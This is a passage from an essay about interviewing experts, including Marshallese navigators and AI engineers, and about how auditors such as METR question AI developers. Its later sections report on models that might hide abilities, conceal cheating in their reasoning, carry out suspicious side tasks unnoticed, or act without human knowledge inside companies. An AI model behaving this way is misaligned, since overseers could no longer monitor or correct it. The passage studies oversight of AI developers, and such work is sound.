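Klein and MacGregor admit that the cues behind fast recognition were particularly hard to obtain, because experts are hardly conscious of them. Cues were easier to recover when the expert had had time to think. They also report that people remembered critical incidents well even after a year, but a vivid memory can be wrong, and they had no independent record to check it against. Their evidence that the method works is mostly that experts recognised themselves in the reports and that the organisations paying for the studies found them useful. The method is popular. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*,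 a systematic review, found 36 studies that used it, compared with four that used thinking aloud.

Even careful questioning can fail if the wrong expert is chosen. Klein and MacGregor warn that organisations tend to judge expertise by rank or years of service, neither of which is a reliable guide to skill. Winkler began with two chiefs but learned most from a navigator. Klein and MacGregor also warn that experts may be unwilling to contradict each other in public.

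### Thinking aloud and watching the replay

An interview about the past depends on memory, so an alternative is to have the expert say what he is thinking as he works. *BC Protocol* (2026) traces this and other interview methods to the builders of "expert systems" in the 1980s and 1990s, who wanted to turn human judgement into formal if-then rules. It instead proposes a structured dialogue between two experts, whose reasoning in ordinary language would be used to train AI models.

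The surgeons in Los Angeles still left things out when they thought aloud, and the method is slow. *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) compared thinking aloud with structured interviews, sorting cards into groups, and questions that work up and down a hierarchy of concepts, with eight experts in each of two fields. Thinking aloud was the least efficient of the four. But both fields involved classifying things, which suits card sorting, so the ranking might not hold for someone steering a canoe or repairing a training run.

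Recording experts lets them work undisturbed and comment later without relying on memory alone. For *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, researchers showed nine specialists short videos of bypass operations and interviewed them about what they saw. The interviews produced 137 items, including 33 decision points and 43 pitfalls. An AI engineer's code changes, test results and messages to colleagues form a similar record, and an auditor could interview the engineer about it.

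Interviewers can also create the incident they ask about. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues adapted methods usually reserved for a handful of people to 102 anaesthetists, who worked through four simulated emergencies. Everyone faced the same events, so their answers could not differ because they had chosen different stories. An auditor might similarly give five engineers the same invented fault in a filter and ask each what they would check first.

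### Teaching back

In teaching back, the questioner explains the matter to the expert in the questioner's own words, the expert corrects the explanation, and they repeat this until the expert has nothing left to correct. This brings out what the expert left out, because a mistake prompts the expert to explain, as group B's proposals for the compiler prompted group A to do in Naur's example.

Krames' *The teach-back method* (2015) traces one of the earliest mentions of the technique to a 1987 book on expert systems. Doctors now use it to check whether patients have understood them. *Perception Versus Reality* (Feinberg, Ogrodnick and colleagues, 2019) explains that simply asking patients whether they understand fails because they often just say yes, and many then leave with little idea of how to take their medicines. An auditor who nods through an engineer's explanation may likewise have understood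 little of it.

The expert may agree with a summary only because he is tired or polite, or thinks it is close enough. This is more likely when the summary is vague, since there is little in it to correct. The questioner should therefore describe a case they have not discussed and predict what the expert would do. The expert is very likely to correct a wrong prediction, and a right one gives the questioner some evidence that he has understood.

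### Winkler's questions

Winkler arrived at parts of these methods on his own. He questioned his informants with the charts in front of them. Clark and colleagues found some support for working from an object in this way, since surgeons who made heavy use of instruments and visual aids described the steps more completely. With a chart, the questioner can also turn a general question into a specific one by pointing to a stick and asking about it.

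Winkler also settled the meaning of terms before he explained any charts, at least in the published article, which was sensible after the trouble with the word "currents" in 1896. He kept returning to the same questions, which annoyed Lojak. He meant his objection to the positions of the shells as a criticism, but it worked like teaching back.

There is no sign that Winkler asked anyone to describe a particular voyage. He asked what the sticks meant and how people navigated, so he got the general scheme that a chief might teach a pupil. A story about one passage, including a night when the crew missed the okar, would have shown which signs the navigator used and which he ignored.

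Winkler also does not seem to have asked how the navigators' answers would change under different conditions. For example, he could have asked Laumanuan, through de Brum, where to look for the crossing waves after several days of strong west wind, the problem that Korent Joel later solved at sea.

Above all, Winkler never watched the navigators at work. Even a day outside the lagoon with Laumanuan might have shown him when Laumanuan looked at the water, when he lay down to feel the hull and what made him change course. Winkler could have noted when Laumanuan reacted and asked him about it afterwards. Genz and Kelen later combined observation at sea with a form of teaching back.

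### An invented interview about a safety filter

The following example is invented. The company, the engineer and all the figures are imaginary.

A company's AI assistant has a filter that scores each request from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to seek help with making a dangerous chemical. The filter blocks any request that scores 0.80 or more. The only explanation in the system card is that the company chose this threshold to balance safety and usefulness. An auditor interviews the engineer who set it, with the change log in front of them both.

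| Step | The auditor's question | The engineer's answer | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | Why is the threshold 0.80? | It gave the best balance between safety and usefulness. | Nothing that was not in the system card |
| Choose an incident | When did you last change it? | In March. Chemistry teachers complained that the assistant refused ordinary questions, so we raised it from 0.70. | The event that led to the present number |
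| Build a timeline | What happened between the first complaint and the change? | The complaints came on Monday. On Wednesday two of us tried three thresholds on 1,000 harmless requests and 200 dangerous ones. We made the change on Thursday, before a customer demonstration. | The size of the test, who ran it and the deadline they faced |
| Probe the decision | What did you look at, and what would a new colleague have missed? | I read the requests that scored just below each threshold. A new colleague would have looked only at the totals. At 0.90, dangerous requests written as fiction were getting through. | An unwritten check, and the reason for rejecting 0.90 |
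| Vary the facts | What if someone had retrained the filter after that? | We would have to repeat the test, because a score of 0.80 might mean something different. In fact we did retrain it, in June, and I don't think anyone repeated the test. | The threshold may be out of date |
| Teach back | So the change helped the teachers without making the assistant less safe? | No, 20 of the 200 dangerous requests got past the filter instead of 10. We accepted that because a second filter checks the answers, and it stopped 16 of the 20. | The choice depends on a second filter |

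The first answer is honest, but somebody who had never worked on the filter could have given it. Burton and colleagues found that people who knew nothing about a subject could construct a plausible body of knowledge about it from common sense. An answer that merely sounds reasonable is therefore poor evidence that the speaker took part in the decision.

The question about retraining leads to the most important discovery, although the auditor did not know that anyone had retrained the filter. The engineer knew that a new filter needs a new test and that the company had a new filter, but had not connected the two facts. Asking for the reasons behind the threshold would not have revealed this, because it wasn't one of the reasons.

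Teaching back brings out a condition that the engineer had taken for granted: both filters were working when four of the 200 dangerous requests got through in the March test. If the second filter failed, or the company switched it off for some customers, 20 would get through. An auditor who wrote down only the first five answers would not know to ask about this condition.

A real engineer might remember less, or might need to ask a colleague what happened in June. The auditor could also spend another hour watching the engineer choose a threshold for a new set of requests. That would show whether the engineer regularly reads the borderline cases or did so only once.

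### AI models as interviewers

A human interviewer needs time and training to do this well. Militello (2026) describes a simplified version of cognitive task analysis, first published in 1998, for people who have not studied psychology. AI models could reduce the work much further, since they can conduct many interviews at once and transcribe and sort the answers.

So far, researchers have published more about building and scoring AI interviewers than about whether those interviewers learn more from experts than human interviewers do. The most informative trial did not use experts. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), AI models interviewed 46 people and tried to predict 25 decisions each of them had made. Every interview had the same core questions, but the follow-up questions were fixed in some and adapted by the model to the answers in others. Adaptive questions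 helped the models infer people's personalities but not predict their decisions.

That result should caution auditors, because an interview can seem perceptive without helping the questioner predict what the person would do. However, those interviews were meant to produce a general portrait. The critical decision method focuses on particular decisions, so an AI interviewer that followed its steps might do better. Testing this would require experts whose later decisions are on record.

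*Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) describes a good way to check an AI interviewer's technique. The researchers built the interviewer with the founder of a method for asking people what was in their minds at particular moments. They gave it the participants' answers from old interviews, one at a time, and compared the approach it chose at each point with what the human expert had done next. Among other changes, they made it establish when something happened before asking what the experience was like. An auditor with transcripts of good interviews could test a model the same way, although a model that imitates a skilled interviewer's moves may still fail to notice when an answer is wrong.

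*ReqElicitGym* (2026) tests how well AI interviewers discover what a piece of software must do, including requirements that the client implies but does not state. The researchers use a second model to judge whether each question concerns one of these unstated requirements, and they compared its judgements with those of human experts. In *SparkMe* (2026), specialists in interview research instead rated whether the AI interviewer probed deeply enough and interpreted the answers correctly. *Expert Mind* (2026) is a design for preserving what specialists in the energy industry know, using thinking aloud and structured interviews.

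A developer might refuse to let an outside company's model interview its engineers about trade secrets. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) proposes an interviewer that adjusts its questions to the informant's expertise and runs on local models, which could remove that objection.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) uses a language model, rather than an interview, to infer tacit knowledge from a set of an expert's decisions and write it out, and reports that this can help novices. At an AI developer, a model could compare every past change to a filter's threshold with the test results the engineers had at the time.

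Several rules may fit an expert's past decisions equally well, so a rule that fits may not be the one the expert followed. But a written rule gives the expert something to correct. An auditor could read it to the engineer, ask where it would go wrong, and use the disagreements to choose the next incident to discuss.

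## What agreement between accounts proves

How much an auditor should trust what several engineers agree on depends on how they came to agree. A second engineer corroborates the first if he would probably have said something different had the first been wrong. If he got his answer from the first, his agreement adds no evidence, because he would have said the same thing whether or not it was true.

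Hernsheim reported in 1883, long before Winkler questioned anyone, that islanders steered by large waves, so his informants and Winkler's corroborate each other on that point. *Die Marshallinseln aus der Sicht des Kapitäns Otto Kessler (1861–1933)* (Sdouz 2010) reprints a lecture that Kessler gave after his return to Germany. He said that the islanders steered only by the waves and a few constellations. Kessler had spent 19 years in the region and may have seen this for himself, but he had also interpreted for Winkler, so his account is not independent of Winkler's.

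Claims can lose their qualifications as writers repeat them. Winkler wrote that even a fully trained navigator might be unable to follow a chart that someone else had made. In a 1938 passage that Sdouz quotes, Nevermann wrote that only a chart's maker could explain it correctly, because one school did not know another's teaching. Nevermann was largely condensing Winkler and Krämer, so a reader who counts him as a separate source is probably counting Winkler twice.

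People can also agree because they share a language. Fanny Stevenson and Newell both heard that the sticks had to do with currents, as did Winkler on his first attempt. If English speakers at Jaluit used "currents" loosely to mean swells, all three accounts would contain the same mistake, and comparing them could not have exposed it.

### Estimating knowledge from agreement

Anthropologists often know neither the right answers to their questions nor which informants know them. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced a method, the consensus model, for estimating both from the pattern of agreement among informants. It relies on people who know an answer all giving the same one, while guesses vary. Tennis players, for example, should agree with each other about tennis more than people who have never played do.

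Let D be the chance that an informant knows the answer to a yes-or-no question. If he doesn't know, he guesses and is right half the time, so he answers correctly with probability D + (1 − D)/2, or (1 + D)/2.

The probability that two informants, i and j, both know the answer is DᵢDⱼ, and in that case their answers always match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, so their answers match half the time. The total probability of a match is therefore DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/2, which simplifies to (1 + DᵢDⱼ)/2.

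The interviewer can count how often two people's answers match. If the share of matching answers is M, then DᵢDⱼ = 2M − 1. One pair gives only the product of two unknown numbers, but three informants make three pairs, which is just enough to find all three values of D.

Romney and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Each question has one right answer, which is the same for everyone.
- Informants answer independently, so they match only because they know the same answer or happen to guess alike.
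- Each informant has the same D for every question, which means that the questions are equally hard.

The simple version also assumes that people who are guessing say yes as often as no.

In an invented example, three engineers answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about a deployed AI system.

| Pair | Share of answers that match | Product of their D values |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.78 | 0.56 |
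| First and third | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Second and third | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The auditor multiplies the two products that involve the first engineer and divides by the remaining one. The result, 0.56 × 0.42 / 0.48 = 0.49, is the square of the first engineer's D, so his D is 0.7. The second engineer's is 0.56 / 0.7 = 0.8, and the third's is 0.42 / 0.7 = 0.6. The auditor has now estimated how much each engineer knows without looking up any answers.

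Suppose the first and third engineers answer yes to a question and the second answers no, and the auditor had no prior reason to favour either answer. The three are right with probability 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80. If the true answer is yes, the chance of this pattern is 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.068. If it is no, the chance is 0.15 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.027. The probability of yes is then 0.068 / (0.068 + 0.027), or about 0.72, so the two less knowledgeable engineers outweigh the best one, but not by much.

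These estimates are less precise than they look. If the first two engineers had matched on 74 questions instead of 78, the estimates would be 0.65, 0.74 and 0.65, and the auditor could no longer rank the first engineer above the third.

### When one engineer copies another

If the third engineer copied the first one's answer, his yes adds no evidence, and the auditor has one yes against one no. The two chances become 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.085 and 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135, so the probability of yes falls to about 0.39, and no is now more likely.

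That calculation uses the correct values of D. If the third engineer copies often, the estimates of D are also wrong, because the method counts every extra match as evidence of knowledge. In the table below, the engineers' own knowledge is the same in every row, and they still answer yes, no and yes.

| What the third engineer does | Estimated D (first, second, third) | Probability of yes from these estimates | Probability of yes after allowing for the copying |
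|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 0.70, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Copies the first on half the questions | 0.87, 0.64, 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Copies the first on every question | 1.00, 0.56, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

When the third engineer copies half his answers, the most knowledgeable of the three seems to know the least. The auditor also becomes 97% sure of something that has a 50% chance of being true.

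Three informants can't expose this, because almost any three match rates give three plausible values of D. Four informants make six pairs, so a pair that matches more often than the other five would predict will stand out. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* describes a general check of this kind, which compares each pair's agreement with what the consensus model predicts.

Shared mistakes are another warning sign. Romney and colleagues point out that if informants answer independently, whether one gets a question right should be almost unrelated to whether another does. An auditor can check this by including questions whose answers he can look up. Working alone, the first and third engineers would both be wrong on about 3 questions in 100 (0.15 × 0.20). If the third copied half his answers from the first, they would both be wrong on about 9. More shared mistakes than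 expected may mean that one asked the other or that both read the same outdated page. In either case, those answers came from a single source.

### How well the method works

Romney and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they already knew. They asked 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions and estimated each student's D only from how often the students' answers matched. These estimates correlated at 0.93 with those they calculated from the students' real scores. When they combined the answers, giving more weight to students with a higher D, they got 39 of the 40 questions right.

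The exception was the statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. Most of the students thought it was true, but the star was Kirk Douglas.

Using the answers of only four students, two with high scores and two with low ones, the method got 37 questions right. It gave a confidence of at least 99% for 28 of its answers, and all 28 were correct. The three errors were among the ten questions on which the students split evenly.

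Romney and colleagues also calculated how many informants an interviewer needs. With an average D of 0.7, nine people are enough to settle 95% of yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence. With an average of 0.5, it takes 23. These are minimums, and they apply only if the assumptions hold.

The method fails most dangerously when people are sure of a wrong answer. It assumes that people who don't know the answer will guess, and that their guesses will partly cancel out. People who have all learned the same error give the same wrong answer, and Romney and colleagues acknowledge that the method works badly in that case. If a developer's lawyers give 20 engineers the wrong date in a briefing before an audit, the auditor will hear that date from all 20.

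The method also recovers what a group believes, which may not be true. Winkler's informants and two of the modern experts, Thomas Bokin and Korent Joel, attributed the path between islands to swells from opposite directions. Their agreement is good evidence that navigators taught this explanation, but it cannot outweigh the physical evidence that the explanation is wrong.

### Nelu, Lojak and Laumanuan

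Winkler had three Marshallese informants, the minimum for the consensus model. But he did not ask them all the same list of questions, and he seldom recorded who told him what, so nobody can now work out how often their answers agreed.

A high rate of agreement would have been hard to interpret anyway, because Lojak knew that Nelu had already talked. If he had heard Nelu's answers, he could have copied them, or contradicted them to show that he knew better.

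Laumanuan was Lojak's subordinate. Kessler's lecture describes how much power a chief could have over his followers. A commoner received a piece of land from the chief, took what he needed to live on, left the rest to the chief and owed him labour on his ships. When one chief died, the husband of the Kesslers' maid had to obey an order to go to the chief's widow, who had fallen in love with him. Kessler was entertaining an audience, and Laumanuan's exact rank is unknown, but a navigator in a position like this had good reason not to contradict his chief.

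If Laumanuan agreed with Lojak, that proved little. A contradiction would have been much stronger evidence, because contradicting Lojak could have harmed him, but there is no sign that he did so. De Brum gave him some privacy by questioning him alone, but the answers went to Winkler, who could have repeated them to Lojak. A junior engineer is in a similar position when their manager has already spoken to the auditor.

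Contradictions were no easier to interpret. Winkler decided that Nelu was a poor informant when the evening's notes did not fit together. Romney and colleagues cite some support for this kind of judgement. The anthropologist James Boster twice asked Aguaruna people to name the manioc varieties growing in a garden, and those whose own answers were most consistent also agreed most with other people. By this test, Lojak, who complained that he told Winkler the same thing every day, was the better informant.

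But the test needs questions with only one right answer, and one stick on Winkler's meddo stood for two swells. Winkler could have avoided the problem by asking whether the stick could stand for the north swell at a particular island.

Comparing navigators' readings of the same chart would not have helped much either. Two competent navigators might have read it differently because neither had made it, and any two who agreed might have had the same teacher.

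### What disagreement can reveal

Informants may disagree because some know less than others, or because they are working from different sets of right answers. *Comprehending Adverbs of Doubt and Certainty in Health Communication* describes these as separate sources of variation. To tell them apart, researchers put the match rates between informants in a grid and use factor analysis, which breaks the pattern into components and measures the size of each (its eigenvalue). If everyone shares one set of right answers, the first component should be at least three times as large as the second, and every informant should score positively on it.

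Weller's data from a Guatemalan town, which Romney and colleagues reanalysed, include a clear pass and a clear failure. When 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, the first component accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people scored negatively on the first component. To check whether there were two traditions, Romney and colleagues tested the other 12 people separately, but those 12 did not agree with each other either.

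*Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* tells researchers that a ratio below 3 to 1 means the group has more than one correct answer. In the Guatemalan case, a ratio that low seems to have meant that the group had no correct answer. An auditor who gets scattered answers about why a filter has a certain threshold should consider that nobody may remember the reason.

People may also disagree because their roles differ. *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* describes a study that set aside skilled birth attendants before testing whether 135 traditional attendants and lay women shared one theory of bleeding after childbirth. Including people with different training would have made a shared local theory harder to find. At an AI developer, an engineer who trains the model may say the assistant will explain how to make a certain chemical, while one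 who runs the filters says it won't. Both can be right, because the model would answer but the filter blocks the request.

In the Marshalls, the two modern experts who labelled the same diagram differently belonged to different schools. If an interviewer had combined their answers into one, he would have lost the best evidence that there were two schools.

Two versions of a system can be harder to detect. In another invented example, three engineers know the version that ran in May and three know the version that replaced it in June. Each knows 80% of the answers for his own version. Engineers who know the same version match on 82% of questions. Engineers who know different versions match on 82% of the questions whose answers stayed the same, but only 18% of the rest. If a fifth of the answers changed, engineers who know different versions match on 69% of all questions.

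If we ignore chance, the first component in this example is exactly four times as large as the second, so the group passes the 3-to-1 test even though it has two sets of right answers. It would fail only if more than a quarter of the answers had changed. An auditor should therefore compare match rates within and between teams even when the group as a whole seems to agree.

*What makes partnerships work?* describes a real group of this sort, whose members shared an overall consensus although subgroups probably differed in some beliefs. After the researchers subtracted the agreement predicted by the consensus, the remaining agreement still correlated at 0.75 with the observed agreement.

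Newer versions of the consensus model allow for several sets of right answers. The one in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) also estimates how hard each question is. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) adds a way to predict how each group would answer questions it hasn't been asked. *The Interval Consensus Model* handles answers given as ranges, such as an engineer's estimate that a filter's error rate is between 5% and 10%. These methods are useful for large surveys, but with five engineers it is simpler to ask each one which version he has in mind.

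*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) extends the consensus model in another way, by adding people's predictions of how others will answer to their own answers. A student who knew that Kirk Douglas starred in *Spartacus* might have guessed that most people would say Burton, while those who said Burton probably expected others to agree. An engineer who gives an unusual answer and correctly expects his colleagues to disagree may know something they don't. He may also be stubborn, so the auditor should ask him why he thinks they would disagree.

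Researchers sometimes use the estimates of D to remove people who are too far from the consensus. This may make sense in a study of what words mean to most speakers, but it would be a serious mistake in an audit. Suppose four engineers know only the old version of a system, two know the new one, and each has a D of 0.8. On a question whose answer has changed, the four can outvote the two by odds of 81 to 1, even though only the two are right about the system now in use.

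### Interviewing engineers separately

The same reasoning leads to a procedure that an auditor could follow with a small team:

1. **Find out how the engineers are connected.** The auditor notes each engineer's role, manager and teachers, and which versions he worked on. Three people who learned a system from the same colleague are closer to one witness than to three, so the auditor should include people from other teams.
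2. **Write questions with one right answer.** Each question should name the version, the date and the users it concerns. About half the answers should be no, or engineers who tend to say yes will seem to know a lot. The auditor should already have the answers to some of the questions.
3. **See everyone alone and close together in time.** The interviews should come before any group meeting, and the auditor should not tell one engineer what another has said. If he wants to set out the facts he already has, he should wait until the engineer has answered. He should also ask whether anyone has briefed the staff, and request a copy of the briefing.
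4. **Ask how the engineer knows.** He may have done the work himself, read about it, heard about it from a colleague or asked an AI agent. "I don't know" is a useful answer, but two people who both say it have not corroborated each other.
5. **Look for suspicious agreement.** The auditor compares every pair for unusually high match rates and shared mistakes, and checks whether answers that use the same wording came from the same document.
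6. **Take disagreements back to each person.** He asks each engineer privately which version and which part of the system he meant. Only after that does he bring them together to discuss what remains.
7. **Keep the answers that still conflict.** The record should show who gave each answer, or at least his role, so that a later reader can see the disagreement.

The fourth step matters more now that engineers get so much of their information from AI agents. Two engineers who have never discussed a fault may give the same explanation because the same agent gave it to both. An auditor who asks ten sessions of one AI model the same question also doesn't get ten independent accounts, because the sessions share their training and are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

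The procedure works best for things several people should know, such as how a filter treats a certain kind of request, and is much less useful for a decision one person made alone. If four engineers have only heard rumours about an abandoned training run and the fifth carried it out, the auditor should not let the four outvote him. Nor can their agreement confirm what he says, so the auditor has to check his account against the records of the run.

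## Questioning AI developers today and checking their answers

An auditor can check an engineer's account against the records only if the developer grants access to them, and so far developers have mostly chosen which outsiders to admit. METR, the nonprofit that assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, has published detailed accounts of what it asked several developers and what it could not print. It takes no payment for this work, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

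### OpenAI's assurances

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, its tests alone could not rule out that OpenAI had trained the model in a way that hid some of its abilities. METR therefore asked OpenAI to confirm a list of assumptions, or "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

The public learned little about the answers. Sato, who works at METR, later listed what METR had cut from the published evaluation, including the exact wording of the checklist and some details about it. Sato added that the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions. But readers can't judge an assurance without its wording, since "we did not train the model to hide its abilities", for example, is a stronger assurance than "we know of no training that would have taught it to".

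METR published a fuller summary in November 2025, when it tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI had stated that it had not artificially suppressed any relevant abilities or directly pressured the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. It also said that it had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically and that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work. METR wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and had assumed they were true.

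By June 2026 OpenAI was giving more access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received updated answers to a questionnaire, two versions of the model, the model's unedited reasoning and information about incidents inside the company. In return, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on unpublished information. The informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

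### Anthropic's ten assumptions and one interview

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic drafted a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to commit sabotage that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes its examination of that argument over about ten weeks. Anthropic gave METR the uncensored draft, an internal critique of it, sample data from Anthropic's tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision about model abilities.

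METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions and asked it to say whether it could confirm each one, with a brief explanation. Several concerned training, such as whether anyone had modified the model to reduce a dangerous ability without saying so. Others concerned access, such as whether METR could get the model to perform about as well as the best Anthropic had seen. A catch-all assumption was that researchers knew of nothing else essential to judging the model's dangerous abilities. METR published the assumptions but not Anthropic's answers.

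The catch-all will miss anything that staff don't recognise as important. The makers of Fogbank could honestly have confirmed a similar statement without mentioning the impurity.

METR then asked to interview people who had not seen the company's answers, to find out whether the answers matched what employees believed. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge on its internal messaging system, and let METR contact them and other employees privately. These are good conditions for an interview, but METR had spoken to only one employee by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

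One interview is a weak test of an answer. Suppose a fifth of the people with relevant knowledge knew that the answer was wrong and would say so if asked. Interviewing one person from the whole group at random would reveal the mistake 20% of the time. Five interviews would raise the chance to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and ten would raise it to about 89%. Volunteers are not a random sample, since people with doubts may be keener to talk than their colleagues, or more afraid to.

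METR also asked Anthropic to let its own staff read the completed checklist. This is an easy way to find mistakes, because someone an interviewer would never think to approach may know better. Staff should read it after the interviews, so that no interviewee has already seen the official answer.

### How "negligible" changed

One of Anthropic's answers proved unreliable. It concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may stop writing about it but keep cheating. The text then becomes poor evidence of what the model is doing, so METR wanted to know how much pressure of this kind Anthropic had applied.

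Anthropic first indicated that the amount of pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. It later described in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 how it had dealt with such pressure on Opus 4 and two newer models.

The answer mattered because Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could hardly hide a bad motive without some sign of it appearing in its reasoning. METR thought that a model under this sort of pressure might learn not to put such motives into words. That possibility slightly reduced METR's confidence in the report's conclusion, though it still agreed that the risk was low.

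There is no sign that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. "Negligible" is a judgement, and the staff who gave it may have been describing how they believed the training worked, without checking. As with the overlap between training data and test questions, an auditor should first ask whether anyone has checked.

Anthropic's public account of the same subject has changed too. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a list of later changes, and one entry concerns Anthropic's practice of not training on the chain of thought. Readers can at least see from the list that the account has changed, which a silent edit would not show.

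The review also led to other changes. METR had raised 17 minor and six significant issues with an earlier version, and the final review contained nine minor and three significant ones. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4, but it kept the estimate private. The published report left out details of how Anthropic filters data, how it trains its models and how they differ from one generation to the next, which cover much of what engineers know and outsiders do not.

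### Answers that only METR saw

A few months later, METR examined a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, some of which led to several rounds of messages. Anthropic's replies and changes to the report removed or weakened a number of METR's objections.

For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. METR considered the published information about the scan seriously inadequate. Anthropic then gave METR more detail about the results and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Staff had done a basic check of those tasks by hand and found they seemed no more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

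Anthropic had reported how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In another private answer, it told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had faults nobody had caught.

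A reader of the review did not hear the answers METR received and has to trust METR, much as Winkler had to trust de Brum after the interview behind the hut. But METR marked each objection that it dropped or softened because of private correspondence, so the reader can see which conclusions depend on unpublished evidence.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the whole review. It allowed METR to say throughout that a review was under way, which gave some protection because the public could have noticed if no review was published. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details without giving them a general right to veto publication.

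### Sixteen employees and a leading question

Anthropic also questions its own engineers, and one of its surveys shows how easily the wording and the follow-up can bias the result. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that those tests could no longer measure its limits. To decide whether the model could automate AI research, the company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

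Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to the system card, three had at first said that meeting it was likely within three months, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with the five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

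METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that even the corrected count was wrong. In correspondence, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", but this was its own interpretation, made without a direct answer. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

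The survey's answer options were a more serious problem than the miscount. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, the report would still have said that none of them thought the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The wording of the form also hinted at the expected answer. Its opening said that the survey was a main input into deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do. Winkler's objection to "currents" may have had a similar effect on Lojak.

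Following up only with the five who had given worrying answers could have made the bias worse. If five people had misread the question, some of the other 11 may have misread it too, but nobody went back to ask them, so corrections could only make the result less worrying. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Asking all 16 the same neutral follow-up question would have removed most of the problem.

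METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence from outside the company. This included METR's own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had largely automated any dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

### A questionnaire for the whole industry

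METR's reviews are detailed but cover few companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks many developers the same questions. The questionnaire in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) had 34 questions in four parts. Sixteen dealt with whistleblowing policies, nine with safety practices and teams, six with outside testing before release, and only three with how companies use their models internally.

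Five of the eight companies the Institute graded took part in that edition's survey. Announcing the results in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) said their answers had given the public critical new information. A written questionnaire works well for a subject like whistleblowing policy, because a company can attach the policy. It works less well for finding out whether employees believe the policy would protect them.

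In July 2026 the Institute graded nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five completed the survey and that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Seven outside reviewers based the grades mostly on public documents, research and news reports, and used the survey as a supplement. They did not have the kind of access to internal systems that METR had.

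A company gained little by answering if it disclosed little elsewhere. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Z.ai, which had answered, received a D for information sharing, the same grade as Alibaba and xAI. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B+. The index embarrasses companies that disclose little, but its reviewers could not have caught a mistake like Anthropic's "negligible", because nobody outside the company would have known there was anything to follow up.

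### From invitations to audits

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR has since used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received unpublished information, including how the companies themselves used those models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small operation without any human knowing.

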